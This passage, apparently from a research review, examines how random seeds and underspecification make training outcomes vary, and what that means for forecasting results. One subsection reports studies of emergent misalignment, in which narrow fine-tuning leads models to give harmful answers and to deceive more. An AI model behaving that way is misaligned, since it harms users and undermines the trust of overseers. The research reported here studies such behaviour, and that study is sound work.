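In this solution, the odds of success, A/(1 − A), grow in proportion to eᵗ. Suppose early luck has left two runs with success chances of 1% and 2%. At t = 4 the chances are about 36% and 53%, so the gap has grown from one percentage point to 17. By t = 8 they are about 97% and 98%, and the gap has almost closed. Luck therefore matters most for problems that the model is still learning when training stops, and much less for problems that every run can solve. In practice, though, a run may never find a solution to a problem.

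Ways of working that do not affect the reward equally can drift apart for longer. Let I be the share of attempts that use a tool, such as a program for calculations. Let C be the accuracy of attempts that use tools and D the accuracy of those that don't. The same analysis gives

dI/dt = I(1 − I)(C − D)

Reinforcement learning makes a model use tools more if they currently help and less if they currently hurt, even if the model could have learned to use them well with more practice. Hu, Lee and colleagues saw tool use diverge in this way among three models fine-tuned on examples with few, several or many tool calls. The share of questions on which the models used tools went from 68%, 59% and 51% before reinforcement learning to 75%, 21% and 5% afterwards. Their accuracies converged, from 59.3%, 47.4% and 43.5% to 67.7%, 67.7% and 66.2%. The models were fine-tuned differently, so these gaps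 are not seed variance, but they show that reinforcement learning can narrow differences in score while increasing differences in behaviour.

In reinforcement learning, randomly sampling the model's attempts adds noise at every update, and so do rounding differences between the program that generates the attempts and the one that trains on them. Large batches and small steps reduce the effect of both, because they limit how far any one lucky or unlucky attempt can move the model.

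Researchers knew about this feedback before they applied reinforcement learning to language models. *Let's Play Again* (2019) reports that in video games, poor initial weights or unlucky early actions can leave an agent stuck with a mediocre strategy that it never improves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson and colleagues (2017) showed how easily differences between seeds can mislead researchers who compare methods on simulated walking and swimming bodies. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), they ran one algorithm ten times with different seeds and split the runs into two groups of five, whose average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. None of the papers they reviewed had used more than five seeds.

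A single split of ten runs into two groups of five is weaker evidence than it appears. There are 126 such splits, and whatever the scores are, the six most unequal would be significant at the 5% level in a permutation test. But a researcher with only five runs of each method can't tell whether chance produced one of those six.

Henderson and colleagues also found that scores depend on the implementation. Two public implementations of the same algorithm, with the same network size, scored about 2,980 and 1,243 on a one-legged hopping task. This gap comes from a difference in the recipe, which includes the code, but it is easy to mistake for the effect of an unlucky seed.

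By 2021, few reinforcement learning papers reported many runs, because newer benchmarks needed so much computing. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues argued that researchers should report uncertainty ranges, because accounting for them can change conclusions based on average scores alone.

### Repeated runs with language models

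Three studies from 2026 repeated reinforcement learning with different seeds on language models. The scores in the table are percentages of questions or problems solved on the first attempt.

| Study | Model size | Setup | Runs per setup | σ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 32B | programming, three rewards | 3 | up to about 0.5 |
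| Zheng and colleagues | 7B | programming, three rewards | 3 | 0.7–1.0 |
| Hu, Lee and colleagues | 7B | questions about images, examples with longer reasoning | 3 | 0.19 |
| Hu, Lee and colleagues | 7B | questions about images, all examples | 3 | 1.08 |
| Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k* | 4B | short programs (MBPP), reward for correctness | 5 | 1.6 |
| Le Bronnec and colleagues | 4B | short programs (MBPP), three other rewards | 5 | 3.2–8.0 |
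| Le Bronnec and colleagues | 4B | contest problems (TACO), all four rewards | 5 | 1.4–2.8 |

Zheng and colleagues tested what happens when a reward for writing programs ignores efficiency. Their strictest reward required a program to pass every test. Looser versions left out the tests with large inputs, so slow programs could pass. They repeated training with three of the rewards. At the larger model size, the strictest of these three gave an average score of 61.6% (σ = 0.2 points) and the loosest gave 61.7% (σ = 0.5 points).

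The reasons for failure varied more between seeds. On the hardest problems, models trained with the strictest reward gave wrong answers or crashed in 49.0% of attempts, with a σ of 3.3 points. Each evaluation used 10 attempts at each of 123 problems, so random sampling of answers alone would produce a σ of at most 1.4 points. The looser reward gave a rate of 37.5%, so the effect of the reward was still clear.

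Hu, Lee and colleagues started reinforcement learning from two fine-tuned versions of the same model. The first was trained on 2,000 examples, three-quarters of which used tools, mostly with little reasoning before each tool call. The second was trained on 320 of those examples, chosen mainly for longer reasoning before each call and repeated to keep the amount of training similar. The second version had a higher average score, 69.58% against 67.47%, and a much smaller σ. On CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, its σ was 1.31 points against 3.36.

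The test had 6,431 questions, which gives a sampling error of about 0.58 points. The σ of 1.08 is well above that, so the runs from the full set of examples probably differed in real quality. It is unclear from the paper whether the fine-tuning stage was also rerun for each new seed, or only the reinforcement learning. If both were rerun, some of the spread may come from fine-tuning.

The repeats also showed that the first run had been unlucky for the full set of examples. The selected examples led by 3.5 points in that run, but by an average of 2.1 points over three seeds. They won with every seed, though their lead in the first run was two-thirds larger than the average.

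Le Bronnec and colleagues changed only the reward. The ordinary reward counts every correct program. Two others reward the model when at least one program in a group works, and the last adds a bonus for programs that differ from one another. On MBPP, σ was 1.6 points with the ordinary reward and 3.2, 8.0 and 7.5 with the others. Results may vary more with the group rewards because, in their basic form, they credit a correct program only if no other program in the group is correct, so fewer attempts determine each update and the updates are noisier. Le Bronnec and colleagues do not test this explanation.

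In one paper's main comparison, which used single runs, a group reward scored 72.5% on MBPP and the ordinary reward scored 72.4%. Over five seeds, the group reward averaged 79.0% and the ordinary reward averaged 72.3%. The group reward's average has a standard error of 3.6 points, so the size of the gain is still uncertain.

Results with a σ of this size may also be bimodal. Runs using the reward with the variety bonus averaged 89.8%, with a σ of 7.5. Four runs at 93.2%, the score in the main comparison, and one at 76.4% would give the same mean and σ.

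### Which setups vary most

The best-supported cause of high variance is a training recipe that fails on some seeds. The two versions of RTE show how much the recipe can matter even when the data stay the same, and the work on BERT shows that better optimizer settings can remove many of the failures. The σ measured with a recipe that sometimes fails is therefore a poor estimate of the σ after the recipe is fixed.

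There is also fairly good evidence that the choice of reward affects variance. If two rewards had the same true σ and their scores followed a bell curve, five runs of each would give σs with a ratio as extreme as 8.0 to 1.6 less than 1% of the time. But the difference did not appear on every dataset, since both rewards had a σ of 1.4 on TACO.

The effect of the starting checkpoint is less certain. With only three runs per setup, two setups with the same true σ would give estimates at least as far apart in ratio as 1.08 and 0.19 about 6% of the time. It is plausible that a model that starts with better tool use would vary less, since less of its behavior has to change during training, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

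The effect of model size is also hard to judge. Zheng and colleagues attribute the higher variance of their 7-billion-weight model to its size, but the two models also differed in design and earlier training. If the three rewards at each size share one σ, the two models' 95% intervals overlap, with the larger model's reaching up to about 1.1 points and the smaller model's starting at about 0.55. Both trained with a learning rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, about a seventh of the rate Hu, Lee and colleagues used, which may help explain why both models' scores were fairly steady.

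Much of this evidence rests on three seeds because the runs take so much compute. One run of the 32-billion-weight model took 256 GPUs about 44 hours, or more than 11,000 GPU-hours. With only three seeds, σ is itself uncertain. The Greek study's σ is 4.4 points, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7. That interval assumes the scores follow a bell curve, but the study's three scores, two near 76 and one at 68.7, may instead reflect occasional failed runs. If one run in five fails, three runs will all succeed about half the time, and their σ will then not reflect the risk of failure.

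## Behaviour that the held-out score does not determine

Developers choose a recipe mainly by its held-out score, which measures performance on unseen examples from the same distribution as the training data. Many different models can reach the same score but may behave very differently on other inputs. A recipe that can produce such models is underspecified, and the seed determines which one the developer gets.

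### Different solutions with the same score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, explain the problem with a standard model of an epidemic. Infected people pass on the disease at a rate of β per day and stay infectious for D days on average. Early on, while almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infections grows exponentially at the rate

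β − 1/D

Early case counts therefore determine this difference, but not β and D themselves. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 grows at 0.2 per day, as does one with β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both fit the early data equally well. But in this model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the 10-day disease, compared with less than 5% for the 2-day disease. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted β and D to early data by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the initial value of D.

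A neural network has far more adjustable numbers than this model, so its training data usually leave even more undecided. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, give the example of photographs in which birds appear in nature and cars in cities. A network can label these photographs correctly by recognizing either the object or the background. Held-out photographs from the same collection contain the same pairings, so they don't show which of the two it has learned. Only photographs that break the pairing, such as one of a bird in a street, would show this. Teney and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, the held-out score does not reliably indicate which model will do best on a different kind of data.

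Teney and colleagues also searched for alternative solutions directly, by training several networks together and penalizing them for responding to the same features of the input. When trained to answer questions about images, three networks gave identical answers to most training and validation questions while relying on different parts of the image. Ordinary training may rarely or never find some of these solutions, so a forecaster still needs to know how often each one occurs when only the seed changes.

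### Stress tests on images and stereotypes

D'Amour and colleagues trained models on the same recipe with many different seeds and confirmed that their held-out scores were nearly equal. They then gave the models a stress test of behaviour that the held-out score doesn't cover.

They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on the ImageNet photographs. Accuracy on the standard test set averaged 75.9%, with a σ of 0.1 points. They also stress-tested the copies on the same test photographs with artificial damage. On heavily pixelated photographs, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a σ of 2.4 points. The sampling error for 50,000 images at that accuracy is about 0.2 points, so the spread reflects real differences between the copies. Other kinds of damage gave smaller spreads, from 0.3 points for changed brightness to 0.8 for changed contrast. Accuracy on the standard photographs did not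 reliably predict accuracy on the damaged ones. Jordan later found similar differences between seeds on sketches.

A larger classifier, pretrained on 300 million images, was much more accurate on the damaged photographs, but its accuracy still varied across 30 fine-tuning runs, with a σ of 0.8 points for pixelation and 1.9 for contrast. These runs also differed in the type of random distribution used to initialize their new weights, so the seed may not explain all of the variation.

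Another experiment tested whether language models rely on gender stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT-large with five seeds and fine-tuned each model 20 times on each task. One task was to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and all 100 models had accuracies between 96.0% and 96.5%. The stress test used sentences in which the pronoun could refer to someone described by occupation, such as a nurse or a mechanic. The rest of the sentence always determined the answer, so the pronoun's gender should not have mattered. For each occupation, they measured how much changing the gender affected the model's choice, then correlated this effect with the real share of women in the occupation. A model that ignores the stereotype would have a correlation near zero.

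The correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 among quite different types of system, so changing the seed affected the correlation about as much as changing the type of system. On a second task, rating how similar two sentences are, the correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Held-out performance was only weakly related to stereotyping on either task, which suggests that a model can do well without relying on the stereotypes.

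Both stages of training contributed to the spread. D'Amour and colleagues report an F statistic, which compares the variation between pretraining seeds with the variation among fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained model. With 20 fine-tuning runs per pretrained model,

F ≈ 1 + 20 × (variance due to pretraining seed / variance due to fine-tuning seed)

The reported values are 7.91 for pronouns and 9.66 for sentence similarity. The pretraining seed therefore accounts for roughly 26% and 30% of the variance, although five pretraining runs are too few for a precise estimate. A team that fine-tunes one public model many times will miss this variation.

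In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 copies of BERT-base, pretrained with different initializations and data orders, and trained five models to resolve pronouns on top of each. On 720 test sentences, accuracy was fairly constant across pretraining seeds, at 62.6 ± 1.2%, but the correlation with real employment figures ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Part of that range may be due to chance in which occupations were included, since a correlation over only 60 occupations has a standard error of about 0.1.

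D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies varied more on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for every familiar camera type, but their reliability clearly differed for the new one. A hospital with that camera could get a better or worse model depending on the seed, and the standard test would not have shown which.

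### Grammar in 100 copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned one pretrained BERT model 100 times, changing only the initial weights of the new output layer and the order of the data. The task, from the MNLI dataset, was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out examples, and two models chosen at random agreed on 93.1% of them.

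McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to reveal shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. The table gives accuracy on pairs where this assumption is wrong. Random guessing would score 50%, and a model that always used the shortcut would score 0%.

| Grammar tested | Example of a false conclusion | Lowest (%) | Mean (%) | Highest (%) |
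|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctor | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists → The artists saw the manager | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised → The author saw the judge | 9 | 33 | 67 |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge → The athlete saw the judge | 12 | 45 | 72 |
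| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor → The student stopped the doctor | 0 | 1 | 4 |

For the first four kinds of sentence, σ was between 14 and 18 points. Someone who had fine-tuned BERT only once could have concluded that it understands who did what to whom fairly well, or not at all.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many solutions with equally low loss, and that small random differences determine which one a run reaches. Later work supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts that Juneja and colleagues divided the 100 models by their accuracy on these word-overlap pairs, and that grouping the models by loss basin gave almost the same division. The basin seems to have little effect on the held-out score, as in the image classifiers of Kwok and colleagues, but in BERT it is closely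 linked to how the model handles grammar.

### Failures that every seed shares

None of the 100 models in the last row of the table scored above 4% on passives, so a new seed would almost certainly fail on them too. All 100 also gave the wrong answer to the same 526 of the 9,815 held-out MNLI examples, which is about a third of the errors an average model made. McCoy and colleagues think some of these examples have wrong labels. Others require counting or knowledge of the world.

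D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with structural failures, where the best model for the held-out data is the wrong model for the intended use. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they suspected, so the marks helped predict the diagnosis in both the training and test images. Ignoring the marks would have lowered the held-out score, so any well-trained model would learn to use them and would then do worse on patients whom no doctor had examined yet.

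A failure shared by every seed does not always have a structural cause. For example, BERT could probably have handled passives correctly without scoring lower on MNLI, and the training recipe may simply have made the shortcut much easier to learn. Researchers would have to change the data or the architecture to tell these causes apart, because training with more seeds would only repeat the result.

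For forecasting, the cause of a failure matters less than whether it recurs across seeds. If every seed fails in the same way, one run is enough to predict the next. Performance on subject and object swaps varies between seeds, so one run is little help in predicting the next, however well the forecaster understands the held-out score.

### Outcomes in two clusters

Sometimes the results from different seeds split into two groups instead of spreading out evenly. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) connects such bimodal outcomes with a long debate about large language models. Most test scores improve gradually as models grow, but a few seem to jump from near zero to a high value at a particular size. Some researchers believe a model must reach a certain size before it can learn the skill being tested. Others attribute most of the jumps to scoring rules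 that give no credit for partly correct answers. Zhao, Qin and colleagues propose that the chance of learning a skill may rise steadily with model size, while each run either learns it or doesn't.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues tested this by training small transformers, the usual architecture for language models, to add long numbers. The training examples had numbers of up to 35 digits, and the test used 40-digit numbers. The models produced the answer in reverse order and had extra markers to help them line up the digits. The researchers trained models with 200 different seeds at each size, changing either the number of layers or the number of attention heads per layer. An attention head is a part of the network that looks up information elsewhere in the text.

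At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that could not. The first highly successful runs appeared abruptly, at three layers in one series and at two heads in the other. Beyond that point, the share of runs above 20% accuracy rose gradually, as did the average accuracy of those runs. But the most common result jumped from failure to success, at a larger size than the one where the first highly successful runs appeared.

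Training one model per size can make a gradual change look like a jump. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the chance of success at five sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and that a successful run scores 90% and a failed run scores 5%. The mean over many seeds rises steadily, from 13.5% to 30.5%, 47.5%, 64.5% and 81.5%. But a researcher who trains one model at each size sees only scores of 5% or 90%. The chance that the scores start low, jump once and stay high is 57%. In most other cases the scores go up and down, which looks like noise. Even a single jump can fall between any two neighbouring sizes, so it doesn't show where the skill becomes possible.

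Reusing the same seed number at every size doesn't solve this problem, because the random numbers then fill matrices of different shapes and the resulting models aren't meaningfully related. In a second task, counting from one number to another, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained models with 250 seeds at each size. They picked two seeds from the extremes and found that, under the same recipe, accuracy rose almost linearly with model size for one seed but jumped suddenly for the other.

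On the counting task, mean accuracy first fell and then rose as the models became wider, but the average among successful runs, those above 50% accuracy, improved throughout. The fall came entirely from fewer runs learning to count long sequences at all. A forecaster who saw only the means might have concluded that wider models generally count less well.

### Exam questions and English questions

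Zhao, Qin and colleagues also looked for clusters in a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with half a billion weights. Because pretraining it many times would have taken too much compute, they replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights and continued training the whole model on mixtures of news articles and MMLU exam questions. They repeated this with 80 different sets of random weights for each mixture.

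When MMLU made up 5% of the data, most runs scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the required multiple-choice format. At 10%, some runs still scored near zero, while the rest scored at least 25%, the guessing level. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher. The runs at 10% therefore differed mainly in whether they had learned the answer format. Some of the runs that had learned it also recovered a little of the original model's knowledge.

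A larger model, with 1.5 billion weights, consistently scored at or above the guessing level with the same 10% of MMLU data. This suggests that larger models relearn the format more reliably, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the larger model made five passes through its data and the smaller one made two. The larger model may also have had fewer runs, since the main text gives 80 per mixture and the appendix gives 20.

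The third task, forming English questions, is the clearest case of underspecification. The models had to turn a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. They could learn to move either the first auxiliary or the main clause's auxiliary. These are the same word in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", and in every other training example, so both rules fitted the training data. The rules differ for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the correct rule moves the main clause's "does", and moving the first auxiliary, "doesn't", gives an ungrammatical question.

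The ordinary held-out examples also fitted both rules, so a model could get a perfect score with either. Zhao, Qin and colleagues therefore tested the models on sentences where the two rules give different answers. They varied the share of copying examples that had a clause in the middle, which encourages the grammatical rule, and trained 80 seeds from scratch for each setting. When such sentences made up 90% of the copying examples, the scores of three-layer models clustered around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Some seeds learned the shortcut even when all the copying examples encouraged the grammatical rule.

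The larger models applied their rule more consistently, but the seed still determined which rule they learned. Their scores therefore varied more than those of the smaller models, even though validation loss tends to vary less as language models grow. Scores can spread out like this without changing the mean. If 70% of the six-layer models had scored 100% and the rest 0%, they would have had the same mean as the three-layer models.

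These clusters are harder to detect than the failed fine-tuning runs of RoBERTa. Those runs scored poorly on the task they were trained for, so a developer would notice the failure and could try another seed. A model that has learned the wrong rule for questions still gets a perfect score on its ordinary test.

### Clusters under continuous measures

Scoring rules can create sudden jumps in measured performance. A model that gets each of 40 digits right with a probability of 90%, independently, writes the whole number correctly only 1.5% of the time. At 99% per digit, it succeeds 67% of the time. Requiring every digit to be right therefore turns a fairly small improvement per digit into a large increase in the score. In principle, the same effect could exaggerate small differences between seeds.

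To check this, Zhao, Qin and colleagues replaced exact accuracy with a measure based on loss, which changes smoothly with the model's probabilities. For each sum, they took the highest loss on any single token of the answer, then averaged these values over all the sums. The addition models still formed clusters, and so did the other models when measured by their loss on MMLU and on English questions. For MMLU at 10%, a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001).

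The clusters remain because few runs fall between them. Suppose a model that has learned the grammatical rule gives the correct verb a probability of 99%, while one that has learned the shortcut gives it 1%. Their losses on that word are 0.01 and 4.6 nats. A model would have to give the correct verb a probability of about 50% to have a loss of 0.7 nats. If training rarely produces such a model, the runs will still form two clusters under a smoother measure.

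Continuous measures don't always separate the groups so clearly. In the counting task, the failed runs had a wide range of losses and formed a less distinct cluster. In the 5% MMLU runs, by contrast, the groups were visible in loss but not in accuracy, because nearly all of those runs had accuracy close to zero. The distribution of ordinary training loss across 80 seeds had a single smooth peak, so a forecaster watching that loss would have seen no sign of the split.

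It is hard to say how often large models split into clusters when labs pretrain them from scratch, because the evidence comes from small artificial tasks and from a language model with two layers replaced. Replacing layers disturbs a trained model in a way that normal pretraining doesn't, and all the other weights start out the same in every run. The ten repeated runs by Madaan and colleagues ended too early to show the jump in MMLU scores that they saw in a single, longer run of a larger model. With another seed, that jump might have come much earlier or later.

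### Misalignment after fine-tuning

Differences between seeds would matter most for behaviour that makes a model unsafe. One example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Ordinary coding tests would not reveal this change.

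Some evidence suggests that the outcome is fairly predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using several learning-rate schedules. They looked for pairs of runs in which one run learned the bad advice at least as well as the other but behaved better on other questions. The largest difference in behaviour shrank as they tested the models on more questions, as it would if most of it were evaluation noise. In most of their experiments, misalignment increased as the training loss fell.

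Changing the schedule changes the path that training takes, so these results are weak evidence that different seeds would also end up with similar average misalignment. However, Zhang and colleagues did not compare repeated runs of one recipe, and an average over many questions can hide differences in particular kinds of behaviour.

The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment by narrow fine-tuning, but the effect was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. A few well-behaved examples at first seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but the models could become misaligned again after the researchers evened out a superficial property of the data while keeping its meaning. If such small differences in the data can change the outcome, a different seed might too, although these experiments did not test that.

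*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures several kinds of bad behaviour separately. Deception increased fairly consistently after fine-tuning, while other changes varied considerably between models. Repeating all 104 combinations in the study with several seeds would have taken too much computing time, so the error bars show the uncertainty from the evaluation data but not the full variation between fine-tuning runs.

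A rate for each seed would be more informative than an average. Suppose ten identical fine-tuning runs give misaligned answers 20% of the time on average. All ten models might do so about 20% of the time, or two might do so 80% of the time and the other eight only 5%. A company that trains and releases one model faces very different risks in these two cases.

### Forecasting a split outcome

For an outcome with two clusters, let p be the probability of the first cluster. Let a and b be the mean results in the two clusters, and σ_a and σ_b their standard deviations. The recipe's overall mean and variance are then

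mean = p·a + (1 − p)·b

variance = p(1 − p)(a − b)² + p·σ_a² + (1 − p)·σ_b²

In the example with two badly misaligned models out of ten, p is 0.2, a is 80% and b is 5%. If σ is 3 points within each cluster, the overall σ is 30 points, and 99% of the variance comes from which cluster a run falls into. A forecast of the mean, 20%, would be 15 points too high for a typical run in the low cluster and 60 points too low for one in the high cluster, so the forecast should give each cluster's rate and probability instead.

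Zhao, Qin and colleagues recommend forecasting a larger model by predicting both the chance that a run succeeds and the score of a successful run. In the counting task, the chance of success fell over a range of widths while successful runs kept improving. Estimating the chance takes many seeds. A single run can only give an estimate of 0% or 100%, and even with 80 runs the estimate has a standard error of 5.6 percentage points if the true chance is 50%.

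The held-out score usually does little to narrow the forecast. D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned their BERT-large models on MNLI and gave them 12 stress tests. For nine of the tests, the rank correlation between the stress-test score and held-out accuracy was below 0.2. The highest correlation was 0.43, for sentences with spelling errors. Scores on most of the stress tests were only weakly correlated with one another. A model that handles negation well may still fail on numbers or word order, so a forecaster needs a separate probability for each behaviour.

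## The best accuracy a forecast of a training result can reach

A forecaster who knows the true mean and spread of every recipe's results still cannot predict how far a single run will land from its recipe's mean. No one who works from the recipe alone can be more accurate than this forecaster, whose accuracy depends on how large the real differences between recipes are compared with σ.

### Naming the better of two runs

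Suppose recipe A's true mean is δ higher than recipe B's, and a lab runs each recipe once. The gap between the two scores then averages δ, with a standard deviation of σ√2. If the luck follows a bell curve, A gets the higher score with probability

Φ(δ / (σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The ideal forecaster always names A and is right with exactly this probability.

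The table applies the formula to the σ values that Madaan and colleagues measured during the pretraining of 7-billion-weight models.

| Benchmark | σ (points) | Limit with a true gain of 0.5 points | Limit with a true gain of 2 points | Gain needed for a limit of 95% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.21 | 95% | over 99.9% | 0.5 |
| PIQA | 0.41 | 81% | over 99.9% | 1.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.80 | 67% | 96% | 1.9 |
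| HumanEval | 1.11 | 62% | 90% | 2.6 |

A real gain of half a point is easy to predict on HellaSwag, but on HumanEval even a forecast made with perfect knowledge of both recipes is not much more accurate than chance. With only the σ values for the finished models, 0.12 for HellaSwag and 1.75 for HumanEval, the limits are further apart, at 99.8% and 58%.

A test of forecasters contains many pairs, with true differences of many sizes. Suppose these differences follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation τ. The ideal forecaster is wrong whenever luck favours the worse recipe by more than the true difference. To find how often this happens, divide the true difference by τ and the luck by σ√2, and plot the two numbers as a point. Both coordinates now follow the same standard bell curve, so the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The forecaster is wrong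 only if it lies in one of two opposite wedges, each with an angle of π/2 − arctan(τ/(σ√2)). The rest of the circle gives the chance of being right:

1/2 + arctan(τ / (σ√2)) / π

With τ at 0.5 points, the limit is 83% on HellaSwag and 60% on HumanEval. The HellaSwag figure is well below the earlier 95% because a bell curve includes many pairs with almost no true difference, and which of those scores higher is mostly chance. The limit is 70% when τ equals σ, 80% when τ is twice σ, and 91% when τ is five times σ. It reaches 95% only when τ is about nine times σ.

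### Predicting scores

When forecasters predict scores, researchers often report R², the share of the variance in the results that the forecasts explain. Let s be the standard deviation of the true means across recipes. If each recipe is run once, the results have a variance of s² + σ², and a forecaster who knows all the means explains only the first part:

highest R² = s² / (s² + σ²)

With s at 2 points, the highest R² is 0.99 on HellaSwag and 0.76 on HumanEval.

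The two limits are connected because the difference between the means of two randomly chosen recipes has a standard deviation of s√2. Substituting this for τ gives a pairwise limit of 1/2 + arctan(s/σ)/π. If noise makes up half the variance, the highest possible R² is 0.5 and the pairwise limit is 75%. If noise makes up 10%, the highest possible R² is 0.9, but the ideal forecaster still appears to be wrong on about one pair in ten. At 1% noise, it appears to be wrong on about 3% of pairs.

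### Where the formulas fail

The formula for R² doesn't require normally distributed noise, and if some recipes are noisier than others, σ² is their average variance. The pairwise formulas assume that the noise in the two runs is normal, independent and equal in variance. If the variances differ, σ√2 becomes √(σ_A² + σ_B²). If the runs share a seed and their noise has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the gap falls to σ√(2(1 − ρ)). With a ρ of 0.5, the accuracy limit for a half-point gap on HumanEval rises from 62% to 67%.

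Clustered outcomes are a more serious problem. Suppose recipe A scores 80% in 19 runs out of 20 and 0% in the other, while recipe B always scores 77%. B has the better mean, 77% against 76%. A's σ is 17.4 points, so the normal formula gives B a 52% chance of winning a single comparison. But A wins 95% of the time, so a forecaster who knows the full distributions would choose A and far exceed the 52% limit the formula implies. A forecaster who knows only the means and standard deviations would choose B and usually be wrong.

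### How accurate forecasters have been

Several teams have measured how well language models predict training results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* tests whether a model can pick the better of two research ideas. Both ideas in a pair come from the same conference paper, so differences in set-up between papers do not affect the comparison. Each pair has results on at least three benchmarks, and the idea that wins on more of them counts as better. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and added a tool that finds and summarizes related papers. This system was right on 77% of the test pairs, compared with 52% before fine-tuning.

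On 45 of the pairs, all about language processing, the system was right 64% of the time and the majority vote of five human experts 49%. With so few pairs, the 95% intervals are wide, about 50–77% for the system and 35–63% for the experts. The system was also right on 64% of a small set of unpublished projects, whose results could not have been in its training data.

*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) is a larger test in which models choose the better of two solutions to a machine-learning task without running either. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses results from public leaderboards and finds that cheaper fine-tuned models match or beat frontier models. It also warns that errors in the leaderboards may carry over into its data.

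Bansal and colleagues had models predict the score after a code change, instead of picking a winner. Each model received a task from a past data-science competition, the current code and its score, an idea, and the code change that implemented it. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts made with and without records of earlier experiments. The forecasts were of how much a change would help, and the study drew on 2,653 experiments that had used about 172,000 GPU-hours in total.

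Zhao and colleagues measure skill against the forecast that a run's metric will stay at its last observed value. A skill of 0 means no improvement on that forecast, and a skill of 1 means no error.

| Study | Test cases | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* | 1,585 pairs of ideas | 77% right |
| *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* | 18,438 pairs of solutions | 61.5% right |
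| Bansal and colleagues | 269 ideas | R² of 0.49, direction right for 82% |
| Wang and colleagues, no records | 598 changes in five settings | mean rank correlation 0.51 |
| Wang and colleagues, with records | the same 598 changes | mean rank correlation 0.77 |
| Zhao and colleagues, pretraining | 150 runs | skill 0.70 |
| Zhao and colleagues, reinforcement learning | 150 runs | skill 0.43 |

### Noise or ignorance

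The scores alone don't show whether these forecasters' errors come from noise or from wrong beliefs about the recipes. One check is to use the limit formula to calculate how spread out the true differences would be if noise caused all the errors. If noise alone held an ideal forecaster to 77%, the true differences would have a standard deviation of only 1.6σ. For 61.5%, it would be about half of σ, so most pairs would be practically ties. The formula is only a rough guide for the 77%, because a majority vote over several benchmarks reduces the noise if a run's luck differs between them.

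Bansal and colleagues had two different models implement each of 66 ideas, which allows a more direct estimate. They measured changes in units of the spread of outcomes on each task, and 58 of the pairs came within 0.25 units of each other. If those 58 all differed by the full 0.25 and the other eight by 1 unit, the average squared difference would be 0.176. Half of that, 0.088, would be the noise variance of a single result, so the highest possible R² would be 0.91. If the other eight differed by 2 units, the highest possible R² would be 0.73, still well above the 0.49 that the best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, achieved. The true noise could be larger, because 25 of the pairs had identical scores, and some of these runs probably shared their random choices or used methods without any.

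Bansal and colleagues also report that every model underestimates large changes. They fitted a line to the predicted changes as a function of the actual changes, and its slope was 0.61 for Opus 5.5 and lower for the others. But a slope below 1 is normal in that direction, because predictions leave out whatever the forecaster cannot foresee. If a forecaster always gives the expected outcome, the slope equals its R². For Opus 5.5 that would be 0.49, so its predictions were, if anything, too large. Fitting the actual changes as a function of the predicted ones gives a slope of 0.49/0.61, or 0.80, which means that when the model predicted a change of 1 unit, the actual change was about 0.8 on average.

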